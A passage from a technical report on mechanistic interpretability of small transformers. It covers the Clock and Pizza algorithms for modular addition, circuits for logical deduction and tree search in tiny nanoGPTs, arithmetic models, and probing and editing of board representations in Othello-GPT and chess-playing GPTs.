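and the vertical coordinate is the same with a sine at the end. The midpoint therefore lies on a line at half the angle of the sum, at a distance from the centre that depends on a − b. The MLP still has to double the angle. It can do so approximately, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLU neurons make an absolute value: |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The two algorithms produce these scores:

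Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))
Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor makes the Pizza algorithm unreliable when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the midpoints don't distinguish them, although their sums differ. More circles help because numbers that are opposite at one frequency usually aren't at another. The fixed-attention model got 32.8% of the answers right when Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in its embeddings, and 91.4% when they kept three.

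The evidence that this model isn't a Clock is strong. With a single circle isolated, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the model's logits, and the Clock formula about 75%. The model's confidence in the right answer also depended heavily on a − b, much more than it did in the model with ordinary attention.

Zhong and colleagues then trained models with mixtures of ordinary and fixed attention. Models with more ordinary attention tended towards the Clock, and the transition from the Pizza to the Clock was fairly sharp. In wider models, it occurred at a larger share of ordinary attention. Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer models, and between 6 and 12% of those with two to four layers, passed a strict test for circular embeddings. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues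 did not explain how those algorithms worked.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are really the same algorithm. They looked at what each MLP neuron receives before the ReLU. With ordinary and fixed attention alike, it is close to

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ)

where the shift φ differs between neurons but is the same for a and b. Neurons of this kind depend only on the midpoint of the two numbers. Across all the questions, the midpoints fill a disc, as the Pizza predicts, whereas a Clock would put them on a circle. The researchers found the disc even in a Clock model that Zhong and colleagues had published. In a comparison of 703 trained networks, which also included two designs without attention, the two kinds of transformer were almost indistinguishable. They conclude that the pure Clock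 is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice.

This fits part of what Nanda and colleagues found, since their MLP must produce the products for three of the five frequencies from plain sines and cosines. It fits less well with the two heads that multiply. The networks aren't directly comparable, because Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues used a smaller modulus, 90% of the pairs for training and far weaker weight decay. Their result therefore doesn't settle how the original model handles frequencies 35 and 52. The differences that Zhong and colleagues measured in the logits also remain, though it is unclear whether they are large enough to count as two algorithms. Both sides agree on the circles, the handful of frequencies and the way the scores add up at the right answer.

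### From addition to other groups

The numbers in modular addition form a group, a set whose elements can be combined and whose combinations can be undone. Another group is the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, combined by doing one rearrangement after another. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks on seven groups and proposed a general version of the Fourier algorithm, in which the network represents each element as a matrix, multiplies the matrices of the two inputs, and gives the highest score to the element whose matrix matches the product. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations of a plane and the scores are twice the cosines in step 3.

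A group has several basic sets of such matrices, called irreducible representations, which play the role of the frequencies. Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks on the rearrangements of five objects, changing only the random seed. Most often a network learned two representations, one that records only whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps and one made of 4 × 4 matrices. Others learned different representations, or more of them. The addition models also vary with the seed. Nanda and colleagues' original model used five frequencies, while a model trained from another seed used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and a third used 40, 44 and 53.

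Chughtai and colleagues take this as evidence for only a weak form of universality, in which networks share general principles but implement them somewhat arbitrarily. Even on a task this small, a researcher who has analysed one network can't assume that the next has the same parts, and language models trained from different seeds may differ too.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) questioned the general algorithm in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. They recreated the setup for rearrangements of five and six objects and reached a different explanation. In their account, the neurons sort rearrangements into classes, such as all those that put object 1 in position 5. Many neurons fire only when the result is outside a particular class, and together they rule out everything except the right answer. Both teams supported their explanations with detailed analysis of the weights and with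 interventions on the network.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that the matrices shuffle a small, fixed set of vectors that the network has learned, which both teams had missed. They also set a stricter test: a correct explanation should let a computer prove that the network is accurate with less work than trying every question. For rearrangements of five objects, their explanation gave a proof that ran three times faster than trying all 14,400 questions. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The guarantee was weaker for the rest, either because the explanation is still incomplete or because the proof method underestimates their accuracy. They could not get any useful guarantee from the two earlier explanations alone.

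## Logical deduction: a nanoGPT reduced to two layers and one head

Unlike a modular sum, which always takes the same number of steps, a chain of implications can be short or long, and each conclusion supplies the premise of the next step. *Toward Mechanistic Explanation of Deductive Reasoning in Language Models* (Maltoni and Ferrara, 2025) first described the small rule-following model used as an example at the start of this report. The revised version, *Deductive Logic in Language Models* (2026), adds a second task, finding a path through a tree.

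### The task and the reduction

In the earlier example, the chain from A to F was complete. In this one it breaks at K:

`E>F,C>K,B>C,A>B,D>E|A>F`

The correct output is `A>B,B>C,C>K,_>_,_>_-0`. Underscores replace the missing steps, and the 0 means F doesn't follow from A. Training a model on the intermediate steps as well as the verdict is called chain-of-thought supervision. An answer counts as correct only if every character is right, so guessing the last digit isn't enough.

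To make a problem, the program draws seven different letters from a set of 20 and links the first six into a chain of five rules. It breaks the chain by putting the seventh letter in place of one premise or conclusion, then shuffles the rules. The query is whether the first letter leads to the sixth. For a positive example, the program changes the query to a letter the chain does reach. Half the examples are positive, with chains of one to five steps.

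Maltoni and Ferrara began with a nanoGPT that could learn the task and simplified it as far as they could:

| | Starting model | Reduced model |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 6 | 2 |
| Heads per layer | 8 | 1 |
| Width | 64 | 128 |
| MLPs | yes | no |
| Parameters | 302,208 | 144,384 |
| Runs that converged within 250 epochs | about 80% | about 20% |

They doubled the width because a single head needed a wider residual stream.

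Maltoni and Ferrara don't consider the low success rate critical, since they wanted to explain a few models that had learned the task. That is reasonable if the claim is only that a two-layer model without MLPs can do this kind of deduction. Their results don't show that training usually produces the mechanism they found, and the cutoff at 250 epochs leaves open whether the other runs were stuck or just slow. They also counted a run as converged only if it wrote out whole chains correctly, which would have excluded any model with a different, partly successful strategy.

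The reduction also limits which mechanisms the model can use. Without MLPs, a two-layer model can do little except move information with attention, so one would expect to find a mechanism made of copying and matching. The original model learned the task about four times as often and may solve it differently.

### The circuit on one prompt

The circuit is a variation on the induction head, in which one layer copies a token forward and the next layer uses the copy to find what came after that token. In the prompt `C>D,A>B,B>C,E>F,D>E|A>F`, the rule A>B occupies positions 5 to 7. An arrow separates the two letters, so the circuit has to copy the first letter forward two positions instead of one.

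Suppose the model has written `A>` and has to complete the rule. The first-layer head has copied the A at position 5 to position 7, which already holds B, and has done the same for the other four rules. It has also copied the new A to the arrow after it. In the second layer, the arrow's query contains A, which matches the copied A at position 7. The head reads B from that position and raises B's logit.

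The model then writes a comma and has to start the next rule. The first layer copies B onto the comma, and the second-layer head looks for a rule that begins with B. It finds B>C, which starts at position 9, and copies the B from there. The model needs some way to check that such a rule exists, even though B is already at the comma, because it must write an underscore when no rule begins with that letter.

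The search also has to ignore the B at position 7, which is a conclusion. Premises always occupy the same five positions, so the position embeddings can mark them. The logit lens also shows that the second-ranked token at the premises is a comma. The search starts from a comma too, and Maltoni and Ferrara suggest that this may contribute to the match.

To produce the verdict, the first layer copies F, the conclusion in the query, onto the dash before the last digit. The second layer then checks whether F is among the conclusions of the chain the model has written. It reads the last conclusion at its own position and the four earlier ones from the commas after them, where the first layer had already copied them for rule chaining.

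| Current token | Copied there by layer 1 | Where layer 2 attends | Next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| the marker that opens the answer | A, from the query | no search needed | A |
| `>` after the first A | A, one position back | the B of A>B, position 7 | B |
| `,` after A>B | B, one position back | the premise of B>C, position 9 | B |
| `-` at the end | F, from the query | conclusions in the written chain | 1 |

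The model does all of this with one head per layer. The first-layer head copies from two positions back at a rule's conclusion, from one position back at the arrows and commas of the answer, and from 21 positions back at the final dash. These links depend only on position. Maltoni and Ferrara confirmed this by averaging the attention patterns over many prompts, which blurs any link that depends on particular letters. The number of heads therefore doesn't give the number of mechanisms, because a wide enough head can implement several.

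Training checkpoints show these parts forming at different times. At epoch 30, completion and chaining worked well only for the first rules in a chain. By epoch 50, the model wrote every chain correctly but got the last digit right only 54.7% of the time, because the links that look for F had not yet formed.

### How far attention patterns can be trusted

In two checks of this account, 99.2% and 99.8% of the attention went to the expected token. Maltoni and Ferrara found the same behaviour on other positive and negative examples. All of this evidence is observational, since they didn't ablate or patch anything. A strong attention link doesn't by itself prove that the model uses the information it carries.

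In a model this small, though, attention is better evidence than usual. After the model writes `A>`, the current position holds the arrow and the A that the first layer added, and nothing there identifies B as the answer. The model has no MLPs and only one head left, so the B has to come through the second layer's attention, nearly all of which goes to one position.

The pattern is less clear about why the head attends there. The match could depend on the letter, its position, the comma or some combination of these. Activation patching could distinguish between the possibilities. If a researcher replaced only the A copied to position 7 with a copied G, the head should stop finding the rule.

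### Decoding queries, keys and values

Maltoni and Ferrara introduced a method based on a truncated pseudoinverse to find out which letter a query, key or value contains. The logit lens can't decode these vectors directly because the head's matrices have moved them into a different space. Multiplying by the exact inverse would return them to the original space, but it would also restore everything else in the residual stream, including what has little effect on the matrix's output.

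They therefore invert only the strongest part of the matrix. Any matrix W can be written as a rotation, a stretch along each axis and another rotation:

W = UΣVᵀ

The stretch factors, or singular values, are the diagonal entries of Σ in descending order, σ₁ to σ₁₂₈. The method keeps the first k of them, with k just large enough for

s_k = (σ₁ + … + σ_k) / (σ₁ + … + σ₁₂₈)

to reach a chosen threshold. The truncated pseudoinverse is then

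W_k⁺ = V_k Σ_k⁺ U_kᵀ

where Σ_k⁺ contains the reciprocals of the k retained values.

A matrix W that multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1 turns (1, 1) into (10, 0.1). Applying the exact inverse returns (1, 1), which doesn't show which coordinate W amplifies. Keeping only the first singular value, for which s₁ is about 0.99, gives (1, 0). In general, W_k⁺Wx equals V_kV_kᵀx, which is the original input without the directions that have smaller singular values. The logit lens can then identify the most prominent token in what remains.

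In TransformerLens, this decodes the queries of the second layer in a model without biases:

```python
U, S, Vh = torch.linalg.svd(model.W_Q[1, 0])     # layer 2, its only head
k = int((S.cumsum(0) / S.sum() < 0.8).sum()) + 1
q = cache["q", 1][:, :, 0]                       # example, position, dimension
back = (q @ Vh[:k].T / S[:k]) @ U[:, :k].T
tokens = model.unembed(model.ln_final(back)).argmax(-1)
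```

(The library stores the transpose of W, so U and V change places.)

Maltoni and Ferrara set the thresholds by hand. They found that 0.75 to 0.85 worked best for queries and values, which keeps about 50 of the 128 dimensions. Keys needed 0.95 to 0.99, or about 110 dimensions. A decoded key is therefore close to the whole residual stream and reveals little about what the key matrix selects. Hand-tuning also weakens the method as a test of the circuit, since the decoded letters might fit the account less well at a threshold fixed in advance. Even with these settings, the expected letter doesn't always come first.

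A more basic difficulty with queries and keys is that attention scores depend only on the product of the two matrices. Doubling the stretch of one direction in the query matrix and halving it in the key matrix changes no attention weight, but it might change which directions the truncation keeps. The method is useful for forming guesses about a link, which an intervention can test.

### Climbing a tree from leaf to root

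The rule model can work one step at a time because each step it writes becomes input for the next. Maltoni and Ferrara call this horizontal reasoning. In vertical reasoning, the model has to work through several steps across its layers before it writes the first token.

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, had studied a task that calls for the second kind. The model gets the edges of a tree in shuffled order, a goal and the root, and has to write the path from the root to the goal. A small version would be

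`3>12,12>9,3>7,12>5|9:3`

where the goal is 9 and the root is 3. The answer is 12, then 9. At the root the model has to choose between 7 and 12, and neither edge from 3 mentions the goal. Going upwards is easier, because every node has only one parent: 9 comes from 12, and 12 comes from 3. So to choose the first step down, the model has to trace the path up.

The actual trees have 16 nodes, each with at most two children. Brinkmann and colleagues built their model in TransformerLens. It has six layers with one head each, a width of 128, and MLPs, for a total of 1.2 million parameters. After training on 150,000 trees, it got 99.7% of 15,000 unseen trees entirely right. Maltoni and Ferrara reached 99.9% with a nanoGPT of the same dimensions.

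In the first layer, the head copies each edge's parent to the position of its child. After this layer, a linear probe could identify the whole edge at the child's position with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 1.00, compared with 0.11 before it. The head also copies the goal to the last position. In each later layer, the head can then climb one edge by finding the edge whose child is the current node and copying over the parent. Brinkmann and colleagues call these later heads deduction heads. They resemble induction heads run in reverse, returning the token before the match instead of the one after it.

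Brinkmann and colleagues tested this by swapping head outputs between trees. If the head in layer 3 contributes the node two edges above the goal, its output should be interchangeable between any two trees that have the same node in that position. They made the corresponding swap for each head, and the model kept close to 100% of its performance on paths of up to five edges. This is much stronger evidence than an attention pattern, because the two trees can differ in everything else.

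But paths can have up to 15 edges. For longer paths, the model also climbs from other nodes in parallel and stores the partial paths at positions it doesn't otherwise need, such as commas. It does some of this before the goal appears in the input, starting from nodes that depend largely on the position. At position 36, for example, it usually starts from node 6. A probe recovered the expected partial paths with an F1 score of 0.93. When the researchers replaced the activations at these positions after layer 4, predictions barely changed for nodes up to five edges from the goal but got much worse beyond that.

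The last two layers also use a rule of thumb that favours children of the current node that have children of their own, since a leaf is a dead end unless it is the goal. The heads attend to every edge except those that start at the current node, and each of those edges raises the logit of its parent and lowers that of its child. A leaf elsewhere in the tree is therefore only lowered, while for a node that is both a parent and a child, the two effects roughly cancel. The edge leading to a child of the current node is excluded, so if that child has children of its own, its logit is only raised.

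How the model joins the partial paths remains unexplained. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) describes one possibility, based on models trained on general graphs. In those models, each node's vector stores the set of nodes reachable from it, and the layers merge these sets. Nobody has shown that the tree model does the same. Brinkmann and colleagues also restricted their analysis to prompts that list the edges from the leaves upwards, although the model was trained on shuffled lists. Early observations of prompts with other edge orders suggested similar mechanisms with small differences.

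### The same task in two layers

Maltoni and Ferrara then gave the tree task to their two-layer model without MLPs. The model reached only 54% after 50 epochs when it had to write the path from root to leaf. When they reversed the required output to run from leaf to root, it reached 99.7% after two epochs and formed circuits like those for completing rules.

The trees and the model were the same, so the difference comes from the order of the output. From leaf to root, each step only requires looking up the parent of the node just written. From root to leaf, the nodes already written don't help the model choose between two branches. The 54% probably includes many trees with few choices to make. In the extreme case, a path of 15 edges uses all 16 nodes, so there are no branches and the model only has to follow the edges down.

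Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent*, proved a related result, that a simplified transformer with one layer and one head can learn the path from leaf to root. With two heads, one layer can also produce the path from root to leaf if it first writes the path upwards and then reverses it. One head finds the next node, and the other tracks the direction and switches it at the root.

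Their model needs one layer instead of two because its input already combines each parent and child in a single vector, a step that the first layer performs in a nanoGPT. The proof also assumes that all node embeddings are at right angles. Still, the result suggests that Maltoni and Ferrara's small model might learn the harder direction if its training examples included the upward path first.

### Training without the written steps

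Maltoni and Ferrara trained models on the rule task with only the final 0 or 1 as the target, and none learned to reason. The models had six layers, eight heads, a width of 128 and MLPs, and were trained on up to 150,000 examples. Accuracy came close to 100% on the training set but stayed near chance on new problems, so the models had memorised the answers.

Six layers should be enough to follow a chain of five rules internally, much as the tree model climbs five edges. The model therefore failed to learn the method, and a lack of capacity is not an obvious reason. The choice of training examples can strongly affect what a model learns. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) trained simplified one-layer transformers to decide which nodes of a graph are connected, which they can do exactly if no two connected nodes are more than three steps apart.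 They learned the exact method when the training graphs went up to that limit. They fell back on a rough heuristic when some graphs exceeded it, and they also struggled to learn the method when all the graphs were easier. Maltoni and Ferrara's chains were already short enough for six layers, so shortening them further may not help.

One earlier model succeeded without written steps, which surprised the researchers. It had two layers, two heads and MLPs, and was trained on 36,864 examples. But it had no induction heads, and further tests showed that it was counting the distinct letters in the prompt, answering yes for six and no for seven. This worked because, at that stage, every positive example had a full chain of five rules, which uses six letters, and the program added a seventh letter only to break the chain in negative examples.

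A model trained on the same flawed data with written steps developed much the same circuit as before, since counting letters doesn't help a model write out a chain. Someone who measured only accuracy would have mistaken the counting model's high score for evidence of logical reasoning. New test problems from the same program would not have exposed the counting, because they would have had the same flaw.

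The corrected program also generates shorter positive chains, and those prompts contain seven letters. The letter count is still a partial clue, because a complete five-step chain has six letters and every negative example has seven. A model could use this to recognise some positive examples, but it would have to handle the rest another way.

The tree data had a flaw too. A full-size model trained without the written path as a target still reached 80 to 90% accuracy, which seemed too high. Maltoni and Ferrara traced this to the program that Brinkmann and colleagues published with their data. It builds the path to the goal first and then attaches the remaining nodes in numerical order, so away from the main path a child always has a higher number than its parent. An edge from 14 to 6 can therefore only start at a node on the main path, and a model can use such edges to identify part of the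 route without tracing it. When Maltoni and Ferrara removed the bias, accuracy fell to between 50 and 60%.

The run with written paths reached 99.9% accuracy, but it used trees from the same file, so its accuracy alone doesn't prove that the model climbs from the goal. Brinkmann and colleagues' swaps are better evidence, at least for paths of up to five edges. The swapped outputs came from trees with different numbering, so a model that relied on the numbering through those heads should have done worse.

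It is less obvious why writing the path helps, since the model must work out the first step before it has written anything. Maltoni and Ferrara suggest that the path provides easier practice. The last nodes are close to the goal, so the model can find them by climbing only a few steps up the tree. It can learn these first, then extend the method to nodes higher up. After one epoch, the model was much more accurate on nodes near the goal and solved whole paths only if they had one or very few steps. By epoch 10, it could reliably solve longer ones. This order fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since models tend to learn easy cases first in most training. Training on only the first node of each path, with the trees sorted from short to long, would show whether easier practice is enough on its own.

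### Arithmetic as a contrast

Maltoni and Ferrara had reached a different conclusion about what a small transformer learns in an earlier study, which trained models to add and multiply numbers from 0 to 127, written as seven binary digits with the least significant digit first. They proposed that the model converts the digits into something like a numerical value, estimates the result by regression (fitting a smooth function to examples) and converts it back into digits.

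To test this, they held out 4,096 of the 16,384 pairs of numbers in two ways. One set contained pairs whose digits closely resembled a particular string. The other was a block of neighbouring values, with both numbers between 32 and 95. Numbers that are close in value can have very different digits. For example, 63 and 64 differ in all seven digits. Regression tends to work well between known values and badly in a large gap, so the second set should be harder.

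The 298K-parameter nanoGPT correctly answered 100% of the additions and 99.9% of the multiplications when the held-out pairs had similar digits, but only 82.0% and 80.6% when they had neighbouring values. A procedure that adds one digit at a time and carries should not be less accurate on additions with neighbouring values.

However, the block of values can also be described simply by its digits. The numbers from 32 to 95 are exactly those whose two leading digits are 01 or 10, so the model never saw a pair in which both numbers began that way. The other held-out set left examples of every combination of leading digits in training. A model that handled those digits together, without representing the numbers' values, could have failed on the same block.

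The more direct evidence comes from a different model, an encoder-decoder transformer with 701,000 parameters. A linear regression could read the sum of the two numbers from a middle layer with a typical error of 0.28. When Maltoni and Ferrara removed the directions that the regression used, accuracy on addition dropped from 100% to 0.13%. Removing the same number of random directions had no effect. So that model depends on this information, but the experiment doesn't establish that the nanoGPT does.

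Maltoni and Ferrara conclude that language models can use both rule-like and numerical methods, depending on the task, but the two studies also differ in their models and tests. The arithmetic nanoGPT had MLPs, which are well suited to fitting smooth functions, and the deduction model had none. The deduction model also wasn't tested on a held-out set of comparable difficulty. There are 380 possible rules with two different letters, so each rule appears about 40 times on average in 3,072 examples of five rules each. Withholding every example with the rule A>B from training, then testing the model on chains that need it, would show whether the circuit also works for a rule absent from training.

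## Othello and chess: models that track a board they never see

A rule prompt contains every fact the deduction model needs, so attention only has to find the right letter and copy it. By contrast, the record of a board game lists the moves but not the position, which the legal next moves depend on. Several researchers have trained GPTs only on such records and then tested whether the activations encode the board.

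### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. The game opens with white discs on D5 and E4 and black discs on D4 and E5. If Black starts with C5, the disc on D5 turns black, because it lies between C5 and E5. White can then play C4, C6 or E6. The game record so far is the single token C5, which does not include colours, lines or flips.

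In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a GPT with 8 layers, 8 heads and a width of 512 on such records. The formula 12 × layers × width² gives about 25 million parameters. Each of the 60 playable squares is one token, and the embeddings started random, so the model started with no information about which squares are neighbours.

One Othello model was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 championship games. The random-game model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship model and 93.29% for an untrained one. To rule out memorisation, a further model was trained without games that open with C5, which make up a quarter of the game tree. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

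Li and colleagues then trained probes, classifiers that read a property from activations, to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" would be right about 53% of the time. Linear probes reached at most 79.6% accuracy on the model trained on random games, only slightly better than the 73.3% they reached on a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer reached 98.3%, compared with 74.6% on the network with random weights. The researchers concluded that the model represents the board, but not linearly.

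To find out whether the model uses this information, they edited it. They changed the activation vector x in small steps,

x ← x − α ∂L/∂x

where L is the probe's loss for a board with one square altered and α sets the size of the step. They edited the vector at the last position after layer 4 and again after every later layer, because attention would otherwise bring back information about the original board from earlier positions.

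In the example above, turning D5 back to white should make C6 illegal and make B5, D3 and F5 legal. No sequence of legal moves leads to that board, so a model that had only learned which moves tend to follow which would have no basis for predicting the legal moves there. Li and colleagues tested 1,000 edits that produced boards reachable by legal play and 1,000 that produced unreachable ones. For an edited board with N legal moves, they compared those moves with the model's N most probable moves and counted the wrong inclusions and omissions. The average was 0.12 errors for reachable boards and 0.06 for unreachable ones. Without the edits, the same comparison gave 2.68 and 2.59.

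### "Mine" and "yours"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, analysed the same random-game model with TransformerLens and found that it does represent the board linearly. They labelled each disc as "mine" or "yours" relative to the current player, instead of as black or white. A linear probe was then 90.9% accurate after the first layer and 99.6% after the seventh.

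| Labels | Probe | Best accuracy | Random network | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | linear | 79.6% | 73.3% | Li and colleagues |
| Black, white, empty | one hidden layer | 98.3% | 74.6% | Li and colleagues |
| Mine, yours, empty | linear | 99.6% | 37% | Nanda and colleagues |

The 37% baseline is surprisingly low, since always answering "empty" should score higher. The baselines of about 74% are harder to beat, though they are for different labels. The trained model scores well above both.

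The relative labels make sense because both players follow the same rule, which is that a move must trap the opponent's discs ("yours") between the player's own ("mine"). The labels also explain the earlier result. A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's. No weighted sum of "mine" and "whose turn" gives the right answer in all four cases, but a probe with a hidden layer can combine the two. Sums of skip-trigrams couldn't solve the forward-and-reverse task for the same reason.

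A linear representation also makes editing simpler. To turn a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's "mine" vector for that square to the residual stream at each layer. The model then averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit. When they added the "empty" vector to erase a disc, it averaged 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73. These edits work about as well as those of Li and colleagues but need no gradient descent.

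Because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can also trace a linear feature to the components that write it. Heads in the first layer pass on which squares players have already used. A probe told empty squares from full ones with 76.8% accuracy before these heads and 98.9% after them. Other heads attend only to every second move, which separates one player's moves from the other's. The model also represents which discs the latest move flipped. Subtracting that feature for a flipped disc moved the predictions towards those for the board without the flip, and errors measured against that board fell from 1.69 to 0.49.

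The model's internal representation of the board doesn't account for everything it does. From about move 30, the logit lens often showed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probes first read the whole board correctly. Late in the game, most empty squares may be legal, so a simpler rule might suffice. Editing the board representation in these positions still reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the model was using it there too. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model contains several circuits for the same task.

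### Shrinking Othello-GPT

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained smaller versions on random games. A model with one layer and one head still predicted a legal move about 95% of the time. Linear probes on the first layer were about equally accurate in models with one, four and eight layers, with 90.8% accuracy in the eight-layer model.

A one-layer model may not need to follow the flips to do this well. Even a one-layer model with eight heads has some that attend to every second move. These heads indicate which player placed each disc, and that player still owns it unless it has changed colour since.

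To test whether the models use their internal representation of the board, Hazineh and colleagues took two possible moves from the same position. They ran the model on one move, edited its activations to match the board after the other, and checked whether its predictions changed to fit the edited board. The edit had no clear effect in one-layer models. A model with four layers and one head behaved much like the full model with eight layers and eight heads, so a small network can learn a board representation that affects its predictions.

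The negative result for the one-layer model is weaker evidence than it seems. The probes read the residual stream after the model's only layer, when only the output step remains. Whether a move is legal depends on combinations of squares, but the output matrix can only add separate contributions, so even a perfect representation of the board at that point would come too late to be useful. This may also partly explain why edits to the last two layers of the eight-layer model had no effect, although the probes there were among the most accurate.

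Another option is to shrink the board, as Wong (2025) did in *othello gpt 0* by training a model with 6 million parameters on 6 × 6 Othello. The model predicts legal moves 99.97% of the time, and linear probes again recover the board state from its activations.

### Chess from the characters of a game record

The Othello results left open whether a model needs random games to learn the board, because edits that worked on the model trained on random games had worked poorly on the one trained on championship games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected the cause was too few championship games and turned to chess, for which the website Lichess offers billions of human games.

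Karvonen trained two models on 16 million chess games written in standard notation, such as `1.e4 e5 2.Nf3`. Each character is a token, so the models also had to learn how to spell a move. One model has 8 layers and 25 million parameters, and the other has 16 layers and 50 million parameters. Both have 8 heads per layer and a width of 512. The smaller one took 72 hours to train on a single RTX 3090, a graphics card for gaming PCs.

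Karvonen's paper doesn't name its training code, but several settings are nanoGPT's defaults, including 600,000 training steps, a weight decay of 0.1 and no dropout. This suggests that Karvonen used nanoGPT or code derived from it.

| | 8 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Legal moves | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Win rate against Stockfish 16, level 0 | 46% | 64% |
| Board probe | 99.1% | 99.6% |
| Board probe, random network | 75.0% | 74.7% |
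| Skill probe | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| Skill probe, random network | 70.2% | 69.3% |

The lowest level of Stockfish, a chess program, plays at a rating of roughly 1300. Draws count as half a win. In a sample of 100 games, none still matched a game in the training data by the tenth turn, so the models weren't replaying stored games.

The board probe sorts each square into 13 classes, one for empty and one for each type of piece on each side. Karvonen trained separate probes for White's and Black's moves, following the "mine" and "yours" finding. But within each probe, "mine" always means the same colour, so the probes' success doesn't show whether the chess models encode pieces as "mine" and "yours" or as White and Black.

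Karvonen trained the skill probe to distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050, using ratings the models never saw. Estimating skill helps predict moves because weak and strong players choose different ones.

To test the board representation, Karvonen found a piece that the model was about to move and subtracted that piece's probe vector from the residual stream, leaving the text of the game unchanged. Of the 16-layer model's next moves, 92.0% were legal on a board without the piece, compared with 40.5% without the edit. Most of the unedited model's illegal moves used the missing piece, so an edit that merely discouraged moving it would also have improved the score. But the edited model also made more moves that were illegal on the real board, because it moved other pieces onto the square that the edit had cleared. This is better evidence that it treated the square as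 empty. However, the edits also made the positions of some other pieces less distinct.

Karvonen also built a skill vector by averaging the activations over 2,000 games between strong players and subtracting the average over 2,000 games between weak players. Adding this vector raised the 16-layer model's win rate only from 69.6% to 72.3% in ordinary games, but from 16.7% to 43.2% in games that began with 20 random moves. The skill probe had classified 99.4% of these random-opening games as low-skill. The model probably predicted weak moves in them because the opening looked like weak play, even though it could predict stronger ones.

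Karvonen tested the board probe only on human games, which cover a small part of what the rules allow. Walker and Lyons (2026), in *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, trained networks to output the full position after every move, including castling rights and move counters. Their largest networks, a transformer and three recurrent designs with 35 to 43 million parameters, got the entire position right at least 99.95% of the time on human games and between 96.6% and 99.0% of the time on random legal games of the same length. So even networks trained directly on the board rely partly on what human games usually look like.

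### One model of the game or many local rules

Li and colleagues use "world model" to mean an understandable model of the process that produced the training data. Researchers can read the board from the network's activations and edit it to change the predictions, which is strong evidence that the network has at least part of such a model. They disagree about whether it also has the rest, especially a general procedure for updating the board.

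*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 post, argues that the model instead combines many independent rules, each for a small part of the board. In one example, a neuron in an early layer implements the rule that if the opponent has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 now belong to the opponent. The rule is often but not always right, because the move on A4 might have trapped discs in another direction.

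In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) fitted a small decision tree to each MLP neuron, predicting its activation from at most four successive questions, such as whether C3 is empty or whether the last move flipped D4. In layer 5, counting from zero, these trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Replacing such neurons with their trees' predictions kept the model's accuracy high, but replacing them with their average activations reduced it sharply.

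Singh and colleagues also tested individual rules. A move can be legal because of a diagonal or a row, for example, so they removed the neurons for one pattern and compared positions where that pattern made the move legal with positions where a different pattern did. Outside the centre of the board, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the matching positions and 0.76% of the others. The neurons are therefore specific to their patterns, but in most cases the model could still predict the move without them. The researchers conclude that other mechanisms must contribute.

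Using local rules to choose legal moves isn't evidence against a world model, because Othello's own rule has that form. A square is legal if any one of several line patterns is present, and a bank of neurons that each detect a pattern is a natural way to compute this. Local rules are stronger evidence against a world model in the earlier layers, which have to compute who owns each disc. A program would update the board after every move, but an eight-layer transformer can't apply 60 updates in sequence. A comment on the 2024 post makes a similar point, that a bag of heuristics may be close to the best algorithm for this architecture. If so, the model could have learned to approximate the game well without learning a compact statement of its rules.

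Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, use the term for something other than a board, namely a graph of which moves made which later moves possible. Their argument starts from a similarity between two equations. In a linear causal model, each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus an independent term, which gives

X = GX + U, and so X = (I − G)⁻¹U

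where G holds the strength of each direct effect. An attention head computes Z = AV, where A is its attention pattern and V its values. If V plays the part of U, then A, after rescaling, plays the part of (I − G)⁻¹. Statistical tests on the attention pattern can then recover a graph, along with a score for how clear that graph is.

On random games, the championship Othello model predicted a legal move about 95% of the time. Its predictions were more often legal when the graph was clearer, but when games were cut off at a fixed length, the difference was significant only between 15 and 22 moves. Removing the heads with the clearest graphs also did more damage than removing those with the least clear graphs.

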